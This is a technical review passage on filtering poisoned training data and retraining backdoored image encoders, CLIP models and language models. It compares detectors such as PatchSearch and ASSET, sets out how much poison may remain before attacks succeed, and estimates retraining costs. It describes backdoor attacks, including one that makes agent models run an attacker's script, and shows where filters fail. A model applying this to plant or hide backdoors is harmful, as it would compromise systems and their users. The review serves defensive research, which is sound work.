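OTCCLIP adds two losses as well as new captions, so the captions alone don't account for its lead. When Zhang and colleagues kept those losses but matched whole images with whole captions, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.9% to 36.5%, so OTCCLIP's finer matching helps. They didn't compare OTCCLIP with deleting the suspect pairs and retraining, so their results don't show whether restoring data is better than discarding it.

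A developer could cover the suspicious window in each flagged image with a crop from another image and keep the rest, instead of deleting the whole image. This should help most when the poison covers a large part of one category, as it did at a 1.0% poison rate, when PatchSearch deleted nearly every training image of the target category. The window sometimes misses the trigger, so the developer would have to run the poison classifier again on the covered images and delete any that it still flagged.

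## Do filters find poison they were not designed for?

Retraining works only if the filter finds nearly all the poison, because the new encoder learns the backdoor from whatever is left. Most filters reach high recall only on the kind of poison they were built for, and the defender doesn't know which kind the attacker used.

### How many missed samples are too many?

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven older detectors across 56 attack settings and concluded that no detector reliably removes every poisoned sample. They also trained new models on the filtered data, and the results show how attack success depends on the number of poisoned samples the detector missed.

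The table covers two attacks on CIFAR-10. In the first, the attacker pastes a patch on labelled images and changes their labels. In the second, CTRL, the attacker adds a faint frequency pattern to unlabelled images used for SimCLR pretraining. The number of poisons left follows from each detector's recall.

| Detector | Labelled, patch: poisons left of 2,500 | Attack success | Unlabelled, CTRL: poisons left of 500 | Attack success |
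|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 96.5% | 500 | 81.4% |
| ABL | 365 | 88.6% | 399 | 46.6% |
| Activation clustering | 238 | 81.3% | 316 | 36.5% |
| Beatrix | 155 | 55.6% | 133 | 16.8% |
| Spectral | 110 | 48.4% | 494 | 81.3% |
| Spectre | 78 | 34.8% | 498 | 81.4% |
| ASSET | 13 | 2.7% | 13 | 2.5% |

On the labelled data, Spectral found 95.6% of the poison and the attack still worked almost half the time. Pan and colleagues observed that more than about 30 remaining poisons, or 0.06% of the dataset, kept attack success above 30%. To leave no more than 30 of P poisons, a filter needs a recall of at least

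$$r = 1 - \frac{30}{P}$$

which is 94% for 500 poisons, 98.8% for 2,500 and 99.7% for 10,000. An attacker who can add more poison therefore forces the defender to find a larger share of it.

Some attacks can succeed with fewer than thirty poisoned samples. In the same tests, Narcissus poisoned only 25 labelled images and succeeded 99.7% of the time. Beatrix found three of the 25, and the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time after retraining. ASSET found 23, and the success rate after retraining fell to 9.7%.

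The CTRL results fall more gradually, but they cover only one attack and one pretraining method. On ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues' patch had almost no effect on MoCo v2 with about 65 poisoned images. Chen and colleagues report that their Noisy Alignment attack succeeds more than half the time with about 250 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.2%. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell how many poisoned images a filter can safely miss.

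### What the filters take for granted

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, a limit that Tejankar and colleagues state. Even when they enlarged the trigger to 100 pixels, a fifth of the picture, PatchSearch cut false positives from 2,482 to 35, compared with 15 for a clean encoder. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is harder to find, because no small window contains it. Gupta and Passerone list the restriction to visible patches as a limitation of the method.

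PatchSearch also needs a detection model that learns the backdoor well. With MoCo v2, only 52.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. A stricter cutoff wouldn't have helped, since the share among the top five was 52.0%. The attack still worked on the MoCo v2 encoder, so Tejankar and colleagues had to use a different encoder for filtering.

Pan and colleagues had the same difficulty with two patch attacks on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the patches raised the number of images assigned to the target from about 80 to more than 400. Each of the five adapted detectors found less than 10% of this poison. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations among an image's features, averaged 25.7% across attacks, but it found 73.4% of the CTRL poison and less than 3% of the poison in either patch attack.

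The patches may have been unusually weak in those runs. Chen and colleagues tested Saha and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR too, and it succeeded 69.2% of the time. The adapted detectors might have done better on an encoder that had learned the backdoor that well.

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM also assume that poisoned images gather in a few clusters, where a small sample will find them. Whether the sample finds them depends on the settings. With the ambulance as target, Tejankar and colleagues used 100 clusters instead of 1,000 and sampled two images from each per round. None of the top 20 images were poisoned at any of the six pruning rates they tried. Sampling ten images per cluster, at the usual pruning rate, raised the poisoned share of the top 20 to 100%. The fix was simple, but they could tell it was needed only because they knew which images were poisoned.

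Huang and colleagues' outlier detector relies on poison being rare, and it also struggled when the captions were true and the encoder was a transformer. Several detectors for labelled data also have trouble at certain poison rates. In Pan and colleagues' patch tests, Spectral missed all 25 poisoned images when 0.05% of the images were poisoned. Confusion training, otherwise the most consistent of the older detectors, missed all 25,000 when 50% were poisoned. ASSET missed none at the lower rate and four at the higher rate.

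### ASSET: finding poison without describing the trigger

ASSET makes no assumption about the trigger's shape or about clusters. Instead, the defender supplies 1,000 clean images and assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the training set. The method trains a detection network with k outputs, and for unlabelled data its loss is the variance of those outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

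Here f_i(x) is the i-th output for image x, and the bar marks the average output. Outputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. ASSET alternates between lowering this loss on the clean images and raising it on the suspect data, which should leave only the poisoned images with a high loss.

This works badly if poison is rare, because the second step then acts on batches of suspect data that are almost entirely clean. ASSET therefore adds an inner step, in which a small network takes features from an encoder trained on the suspect data and learns to distinguish the current batch from the clean images. Only the samples it distinguishes most confidently go on to the second step, so that step acts mostly on poison.

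To choose a threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses and fits a bell curve to the rest. It then flags every sample whose loss is extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate, but if more than half of the data were poisoned, some poison would remain in the half used to fit the curve.

On the three unlabelled attacks with SimCLR, ASSET found 95.0% of the poison on average and flagged 0.5% of the clean images. Recall stayed between 91.3% and 98.2% when Pan and colleagues repeated the tests with MoCo v3, BYOL and a masked autoencoder. After retraining, CTRL succeeded at most 4.4% of the time with any of the four training methods. The number of outputs didn't have to match the number of categories. Recall on CTRL stayed above 92% with 5 to 1,000 outputs, although false positives rose to 2.8% at 1,000.

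Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that such a detector exists. If P₁ is the distribution of clean images and P₂ that of poisoned ones, the lowest error any detector can achieve is

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1-\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

where the total variation distance is 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. In that case a perfect detector is possible. The result doesn't show that ASSET's training will find it, and Pan and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the procedure to future work.

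The clean images in these tests came from the test set of the same dataset, so they closely matched the clean training images. A thousand images can't represent every subject in a web collection, so ASSET might wrongly flag ordinary pictures of rare subjects as poison.

### Filters against Noisy Alignment

The 2025 Noisy Alignment attack was a harder test for PatchSearch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam. After Chen and colleagues filtered the data with PatchSearch and retrained, the attack still succeeded 61.0% and 77.1% of the time.

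PatchSearch found 46.3% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 49.1% with SimSiam. In the MoCo v2 test, about 350 of the 650 poisoned images remained, and about 250 are enough for the attack to succeed over half the time. The filter also deleted about 30% of the dataset, so the share of poisoned images fell only from 0.51% to about 0.40%.

Other detectors worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet-100. DeDe's area under the ROC curve dropped from 0.87 to 0.58, close to random guessing. SCAn, a statistical detector for labelled data, identified the target category on CIFAR-10 but never on ImageNet-100. Even on CIFAR-10, it found only 11.5% of the poison with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam.

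A larger dataset with bigger images seems to have hurt DeDe more than the new attack did. On Saha and colleagues' older patch attack, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.52 between the two datasets, and DeDe did slightly better against Noisy Alignment on both. Other filters tested mainly on CIFAR-10, including ASSET, may also do worse on such a dataset.

Chen and colleagues also found that they could stop their attack by requiring each random crop in training to cover at least 80% of the picture. Attack success fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9% because the encoder learns from the variation between views, and the larger crops removed much of it.

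### Filters and robust training against BadCLIP++

Image-text models face a similar problem. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs and fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on the data. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time on ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then tested three filters on this attack and, for comparison, on an ordinary patch attack.

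| Filter | What it looks for | Patch poison found | BadCLIP++ poison found | Clean data flagged, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | Isolated images | 78.3% | 68.4% | Not reported |
| VDC | Captions that don't match the picture | 89.2% | 58.2% | 29.4% |
| PSBD | Predictions that shift under random changes | 94.2% | 0.3% | 50.4% |

Liang and colleagues set PSBD's threshold at the median score, so it flags about half of the clean data whatever the attack. Its recall of 0.3% means that almost all the poison scored below the median. Poison therefore tended to score lower than clean data, when the filter needs it to score higher. A defender who removed the flagged samples would have discarded about half the clean data and raised the share of poison.

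VDC uses a vision-language model to ask questions about each picture and its caption. At the reported rates, it would delete about 147,000 clean pairs and leave about 630 poisoned ones, while DAO would leave about 470. Liang and colleagues did not retrain on the filtered data, so these tests don't show how well the attack would work after retraining. The TraceGuard results are also concerning, since that filter found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at four rates below 5%.

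Robust training did little better in most cases. Attack success was 99.9% with ABL, 98.7% with UBT and 97.1% with RoCLIP. The UBT result is the most surprising, because UBT had cut the success rate of every other attack in the comparison to below 5%.

SafeCLIP removed nearly all of the backdoor, leaving attack success at 0.4%, but clean accuracy was only 15.2%. Liang and colleagues call this loss of accuracy impractical. Most of it also occurred without poison, since SafeCLIP reached only 20.9% on unpoisoned data, compared with 59.7% for the original CLIP model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training with SafeCLIP gave about the same accuracy as ordinary CLIP training, although both models were weak. The large drop may therefore come partly from how Liang and colleagues applied the method.

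Their threat model also includes attackers who control the training itself. A developer who retrains takes that control away, but this would not be enough to stop the attack, which still succeeded 98.9% of the time without the parts of the method that alter training. CleanCLIP, a repair method, reduced this to 81.1%, whereas it had almost no effect on the full attack.

### Combining defences and adding new detectors

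Training with i-CutMix can weaken the effect of poison that PatchSearch misses, and the combination came close to a clean encoder in Tejankar and colleagues' tests. This is good evidence that i-CutMix can make up for a few misses on a familiar attack. The Noisy Alignment and BadCLIP++ tests do not include the combination, and i-CutMix would have much more poison to counteract if the filter missed half of it.

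A developer can also run several filters with different assumptions and delete whatever any of them flags. This could work because filters often fail on different attacks. In the *DEFUSE* tests, PatchSearch did well on patch poison and badly on false captions, and Huang and colleagues' outlier detector did the reverse. The cost is more clean data. If m filters make independent mistakes and each flags a share f of the clean samples, together they flag

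$$1-(1-f)^m$$

so five filters with a false positive rate of 5% would discard about 23% of the clean data. Filters that tend to flag the same unusual images would discard less.

Gupta and Passerone propose adding detectors as new attacks appear. Their Poisoned Data Detector, published in June 2026, uses ImageBind, a public pretrained model, to extract features from each image, then passes them to a simple classifier trained on labelled normal and poisoned images. They tried four kinds of classifier, and the best, a support vector machine, separated the held-out images perfectly after training on only 100 images.

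Gupta and Passerone evaluated the detectors on 176,200 images from a subset of ImageNet and two collections of faces. The "poisoned" images carry adversarial noise, small pixel changes calculated to make an already trained classifier give the wrong answer. Most came from one method, PGD, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%. The images share no trigger and activate no backdoor, so the results don't show whether the detectors would find the poison discussed here. Gupta and Passerone measured only detection and did not retrain an encoder on the filtered images.

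The design also requires training a detector on examples of each attack. It could help once researchers have published an attack, because a developer could generate examples, train a detector and scan the stored dataset again. If the scan found poison that earlier filters had missed, the developer would have to pretrain the encoder again or try to repair it.

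## When is retraining possible and affordable?

Each time a filter finds new poisoned samples, the developer has to pretrain the encoder again to get the full benefit of removing them. That takes computing time and requires the original training data, which many people who use an encoder have never had.

### What one round costs

A developer who starts with an unexamined dataset pays for three steps:

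$$C = T_{\text{detect}} + S + T_{\text{final}}$$

T_detect is the time to train the detection model, S is the time to search the data, and T_final is the time to train the final model. A developer who doesn't defend against poison spends only T_final.

Tejankar and colleagues report that pretraining ViT-B with MoCo v3 on ImageNet-100 took about 16 hours, and that running PatchSearch on four RTX 3090s, a consumer graphics card, took 1.5 hours.

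| Course of action | Detection model | Search | Final model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 16 h | 16 h |
| PatchSearch | 16 h | 1.5 h | 16 h | 33.5 h |
| PatchSearch, detection model stopped halfway | 8 h | 1.5 h | 16 h | 25.5 h |
| PatchSearch, backdoored model already trained | – | 1.5 h | 16 h | 17.5 h |

The full procedure takes slightly more than twice as long as undefended training. The extra training run accounts for 16 of the 17.5 added hours, and the search takes up the rest. The 16 hours may refer to training on eight A100s, faster data-centre cards that Tejankar and colleagues also mention using for their ViT-B encoders. If so, the search's share would be even smaller.

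Searching for poisoned images takes much less compute than pretraining. PatchSearch scores about 8,000 images by pasting each candidate patch onto 1,000 others, which takes roughly 8 million passes through the encoder. Pretraining for 200 epochs on two views of each of 127,000 images takes about 51 million passes, and each also needs a backward pass to update the weights. PoisonCAM (Qian et al.) makes 256 masked copies of each image it scores. For 8,000 images, this adds about 2 million passes, so PoisonCAM needs about a quarter more passes than PatchSearch.

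A developer who doesn't know the trigger's size may repeat the search with several window widths. Ten full searches would take 15 hours, almost as long as training a model. Scoring a small sample of images at each width would reduce that time.

For image-text models, the search is a still smaller part of the total. Huang and colleagues estimate about 100 GPU-hours on A100s for each pretraining run on their 2.3 million pairs. Their detector takes 15 minutes on four of these cards, or one GPU-hour, so the sum is

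$$100 + 1 + 100 = 201 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

against 100 without a defence. A slower detector can change this. Cognitive Distillation, which optimises a separate mask for every image, took 11.2 hours on the same hardware, or about 45 GPU-hours.

For CC12M, a larger collection of captioned web images, the reported figures are 400 GPU-hours for pretraining and 64 for detection. The 64 GPU-hours probably include the slow methods tested for comparison, as the detection total for the smaller dataset does. If the fast detector's time grows in proportion to training time, it would need about four GPU-hours.

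### Stopping the detection model early

The eight-hour saving in the table depends on whether a half-trained encoder has already learned the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues checked this every 20 epochs in two 200-epoch BYOL runs. The table shows the number of false positives on patched images.

| Epoch | Rottweiler | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 392 | 66 |
| 60 | 3,145 | 285 |
| 80 | 1,787 | 262 |
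| 100 | 2,690 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 1,927 | 896 |

Halfway through training, both backdoors were stronger than at the end, although the encoders' clean accuracy was more than five points below its final level. Tejankar and colleagues did not run PatchSearch on any of these checkpoints, so the 25.5-hour total is a projection. The projection also combines ViT-B timings with checkpoints from a smaller network and a different pretraining method.

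Stopping training slightly too soon could make the search fail. The ambulance backdoor worked on only 5% of patched images at epoch 80, compared with 21% at epoch 100. PatchSearch already struggled with MoCo v2, where backdoors worked on an average of 14% of patched images.

The developer can limit this risk by pausing halfway through training the detection model, running the search, and looking at the top 20 patches. If they show the same coloured square, the developer can stop training and save eight hours. Otherwise, the developer finishes training and repeats the search, which takes an extra 1.5 hours. On poisoned data, the early search saves time on average if it succeeds more than about one time in six.

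### When the extra run costs little

If the developer already has a finished model when poisoning is suspected, that model can serve as the detector, provided it learned the backdoor well. The developer then needs to run the search and one new training run, as in the last row of the first table.

The first model can also become the final one. If the developer trains it as a normal product, searches the data and finds no poison, there is no reason to train another. With p as the probability that the search finds poison, the expected cost is

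$$\mathbb{E}[C] = T + S + pT$$

At p = 5%, this comes to 16 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 18.3 hours, only 14% more than undefended training. The developer must trust a search that finds nothing, and must have trained the first model without i-CutMix, which hides the backdoor from PatchSearch. With ViT-B, leaving out i-CutMix lowers clean accuracy by about five points, so a developer who wants the higher accuracy has to train a second model anyway.

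Developers can also save money by using a smaller model to find the poisoned samples. If a developer plans a 2,000-GPU-hour run on the 2.3 million image-text pairs, training a ResNet-50 first and searching with it would add about 101 GPU-hours, or 5%. Huang and colleagues suggested this order but retrained only ResNet-50. The PatchSearch tests used a large detection model and a small final one, the reverse of what would save money.

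Using a public encoder trained on other data would avoid having to train a new one, but PatchSearch couldn't use it because an encoder that was never trained on the poisoned samples has not learned the trigger.

The time needed per model also falls when a developer trains several models on the same filtered data. Training ten models at 16 hours each takes 160 hours, and one detection model and one search add 17.5 hours, or 11%.

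### Who can retrain

A company can filter and retrain if it stored its training data and has the hardware. If it kept only a list of links, it has to download the images again and search them for poisoned samples as it would a new dataset.

Someone who downloaded a trained encoder usually has no training data to filter. Language model auditors face the same problem. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from poisoned language models, notes that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data and that an auditor can't count on having a clean model for comparison.

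These users can ask the supplier to retrain, switch to another encoder, screen incoming images or attempt a repair. Published repair times are short. SSL-Cleanse took about 27 minutes on two consumer cards, or 0.9 GPU-hours, to detect and remove a backdoor on ImageNet-100. Running PatchSearch and then retraining takes 70 GPU-hours, based on the figures above. The comparison is rough because the encoders may not be comparable, but the gap is very large.

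SSLDefender's advantage is smaller. Its repair would take about 870 seconds at the specified 500 epochs, just over half the time Zhang and colleagues measured for 100 epochs of retraining.

Retraining requires the whole dataset, but with PatchSearch it doesn't require any images known to be clean. The repair methods with the best results used clean sets equal to 4% to 10% of the training data, or 2,000 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. For the 1.689 billion images at the core of DINOv3's training set, 4% would be about 68 million. Repairing a large encoder may require far fewer, but the experiments on small datasets can't show whether the number of clean images matters or their share of the training data.

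These timings also leave out the work that retraining creates for customers. An encoder trained from new random weights produces different features for each image, so every customer has to retrain the classifiers built on the old encoder. This is quick for a linear layer but slow for a large system with many parts. A repaired encoder stays closer to the original, although customers should still test their classifiers.

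### Whether this carries over to language models

Language models also learn from unlabelled data, by predicting the next token (a short piece of text) in a document, so filtering and retraining should work for them in principle. But researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they filtered a poisoned pretraining corpus and retrained a large language model on what was left.

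In the largest study of poisoned pretraining, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens but left data filtering to future work. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant their backdoor. To get down to that number, a filter would have to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if there were 250, and 99% if there were 10,000.

The closest substitute for a perfect filter is a control experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and taught the models to download and run an attacker's script after a trigger. Models pretrained without the poison never did so,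 and they scored about the same on a set of general benchmarks, at 58.3% against 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall. They trained 4-billion-parameter models with less poison, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. These runs approximate retraining after an imperfect filter, though they did not test an actual filter. The document counts for the two higher rates and the recall figures are calculated from their statement that the lowest rate equals 2,500 documents. An attack counts as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

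| Poisoned documents left | Share of tokens | Equivalent recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 99.5% | 1.4% |

On these figures, a filter with 90% recall would remove most of the danger, but even one with 99.5% recall would leave some. The small rise in the last row is probably noise, since each row comes from a single training run. A real filter would do worse than the one in the table because it would tend to miss the most natural-looking poisoned documents rather than a random selection.

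The greater threat in this study was an ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name. The attack using this trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, but Hu and colleagues did not repeat it with less poisoned data.

### Can filters find poisoned text?

Crude poisoned samples are easy to remove. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a ready-made quality classifier rated all of the attack's poisoned texts as low quality, but these texts were not disguised.

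Poisoned text that looks ordinary is harder to remove. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. After text extraction, standard filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with ordinary comments. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most pages with comments of any kind. A developer who uses such filters already has this protection and still needs a dedicated detector for the remaining poison.

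Rewriting the text with another model removed the signal from attacks that used unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the false claims in more natural comments survived.

The image filters have no direct equivalent for text. PatchSearch can cut a square out of one picture and paste it onto another, but the poison in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack is a rule stated in ordinary prose. An earlier text filter removes words that correlate strongly with a label, which pretraining text doesn't have. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this filter works only for classification.

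### Later training as a cheaper remedy

Language-model developers already train their models further after pretraining, but the evidence conflicts on whether this removes backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary-trigger backdoor survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third stages. The backdoor was also much stronger in larger models.

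Graf and colleagues found the reverse. Their poison made models favour one company over a competitor. In a model with 65 million parameters, it raised this preference by 18.6 points, and 7.4 points remained after clean instruction training. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. This attack has no trigger, so ordinary training examples may counteract it more directly than they would a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. The result is therefore weak evidence that later training removes backdoors.

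Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors from finished models more directly. Two recent examples are *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits a language model's weights.

### The sum for a language model

Graf and colleagues warn that fixing a poisoned language model may require retraining it from scratch. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four nodes of H100 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours if each node has the usual eight. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study had ten times the parameters and five times the tokens, so it would need about 14,400 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. Commercial models are much larger, and their developers would also have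 to repeat all the training that follows pretraining.

The search may not be cheap either. Huang and colleagues' image-text model trained on each pair 30 times, while the detector needs to process it only once. Language models often train on each document just once, as Hu and colleagues' did. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a document takes about three times as much as running the finished model on it. If the developer runs every document through a full-sized detection model, the total is

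$$T + \tfrac{1}{3}T + T = 2\tfrac{1}{3}\,T$$

A detection model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of 4 billion would reduce this sharply. Training it would take about 0.15T and searching about 0.05T, for a total of 1.2T. Whether it would find the poison depends on the attack. The gibberish backdoor was about equally strong at every model size Souly and colleagues tested, so a small model should learn it. But Hu and colleagues' ordinary-trigger attack succeeded on only 13.1% of prompts with their smallest model, and a detector might miss a backdoor that weak.

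Saved checkpoints might shorten the final run. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts to work after the model has trained on a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. If a corpus contains 250 at random positions, the model has trained on about 75 of them after 30% of its training, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor. The developer could return to that checkpoint and finish on filtered data, skipping the first 30% of the final run, as long as the filter removed nearly all the remaining poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model would reach 75 after only 3% of training, and the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.
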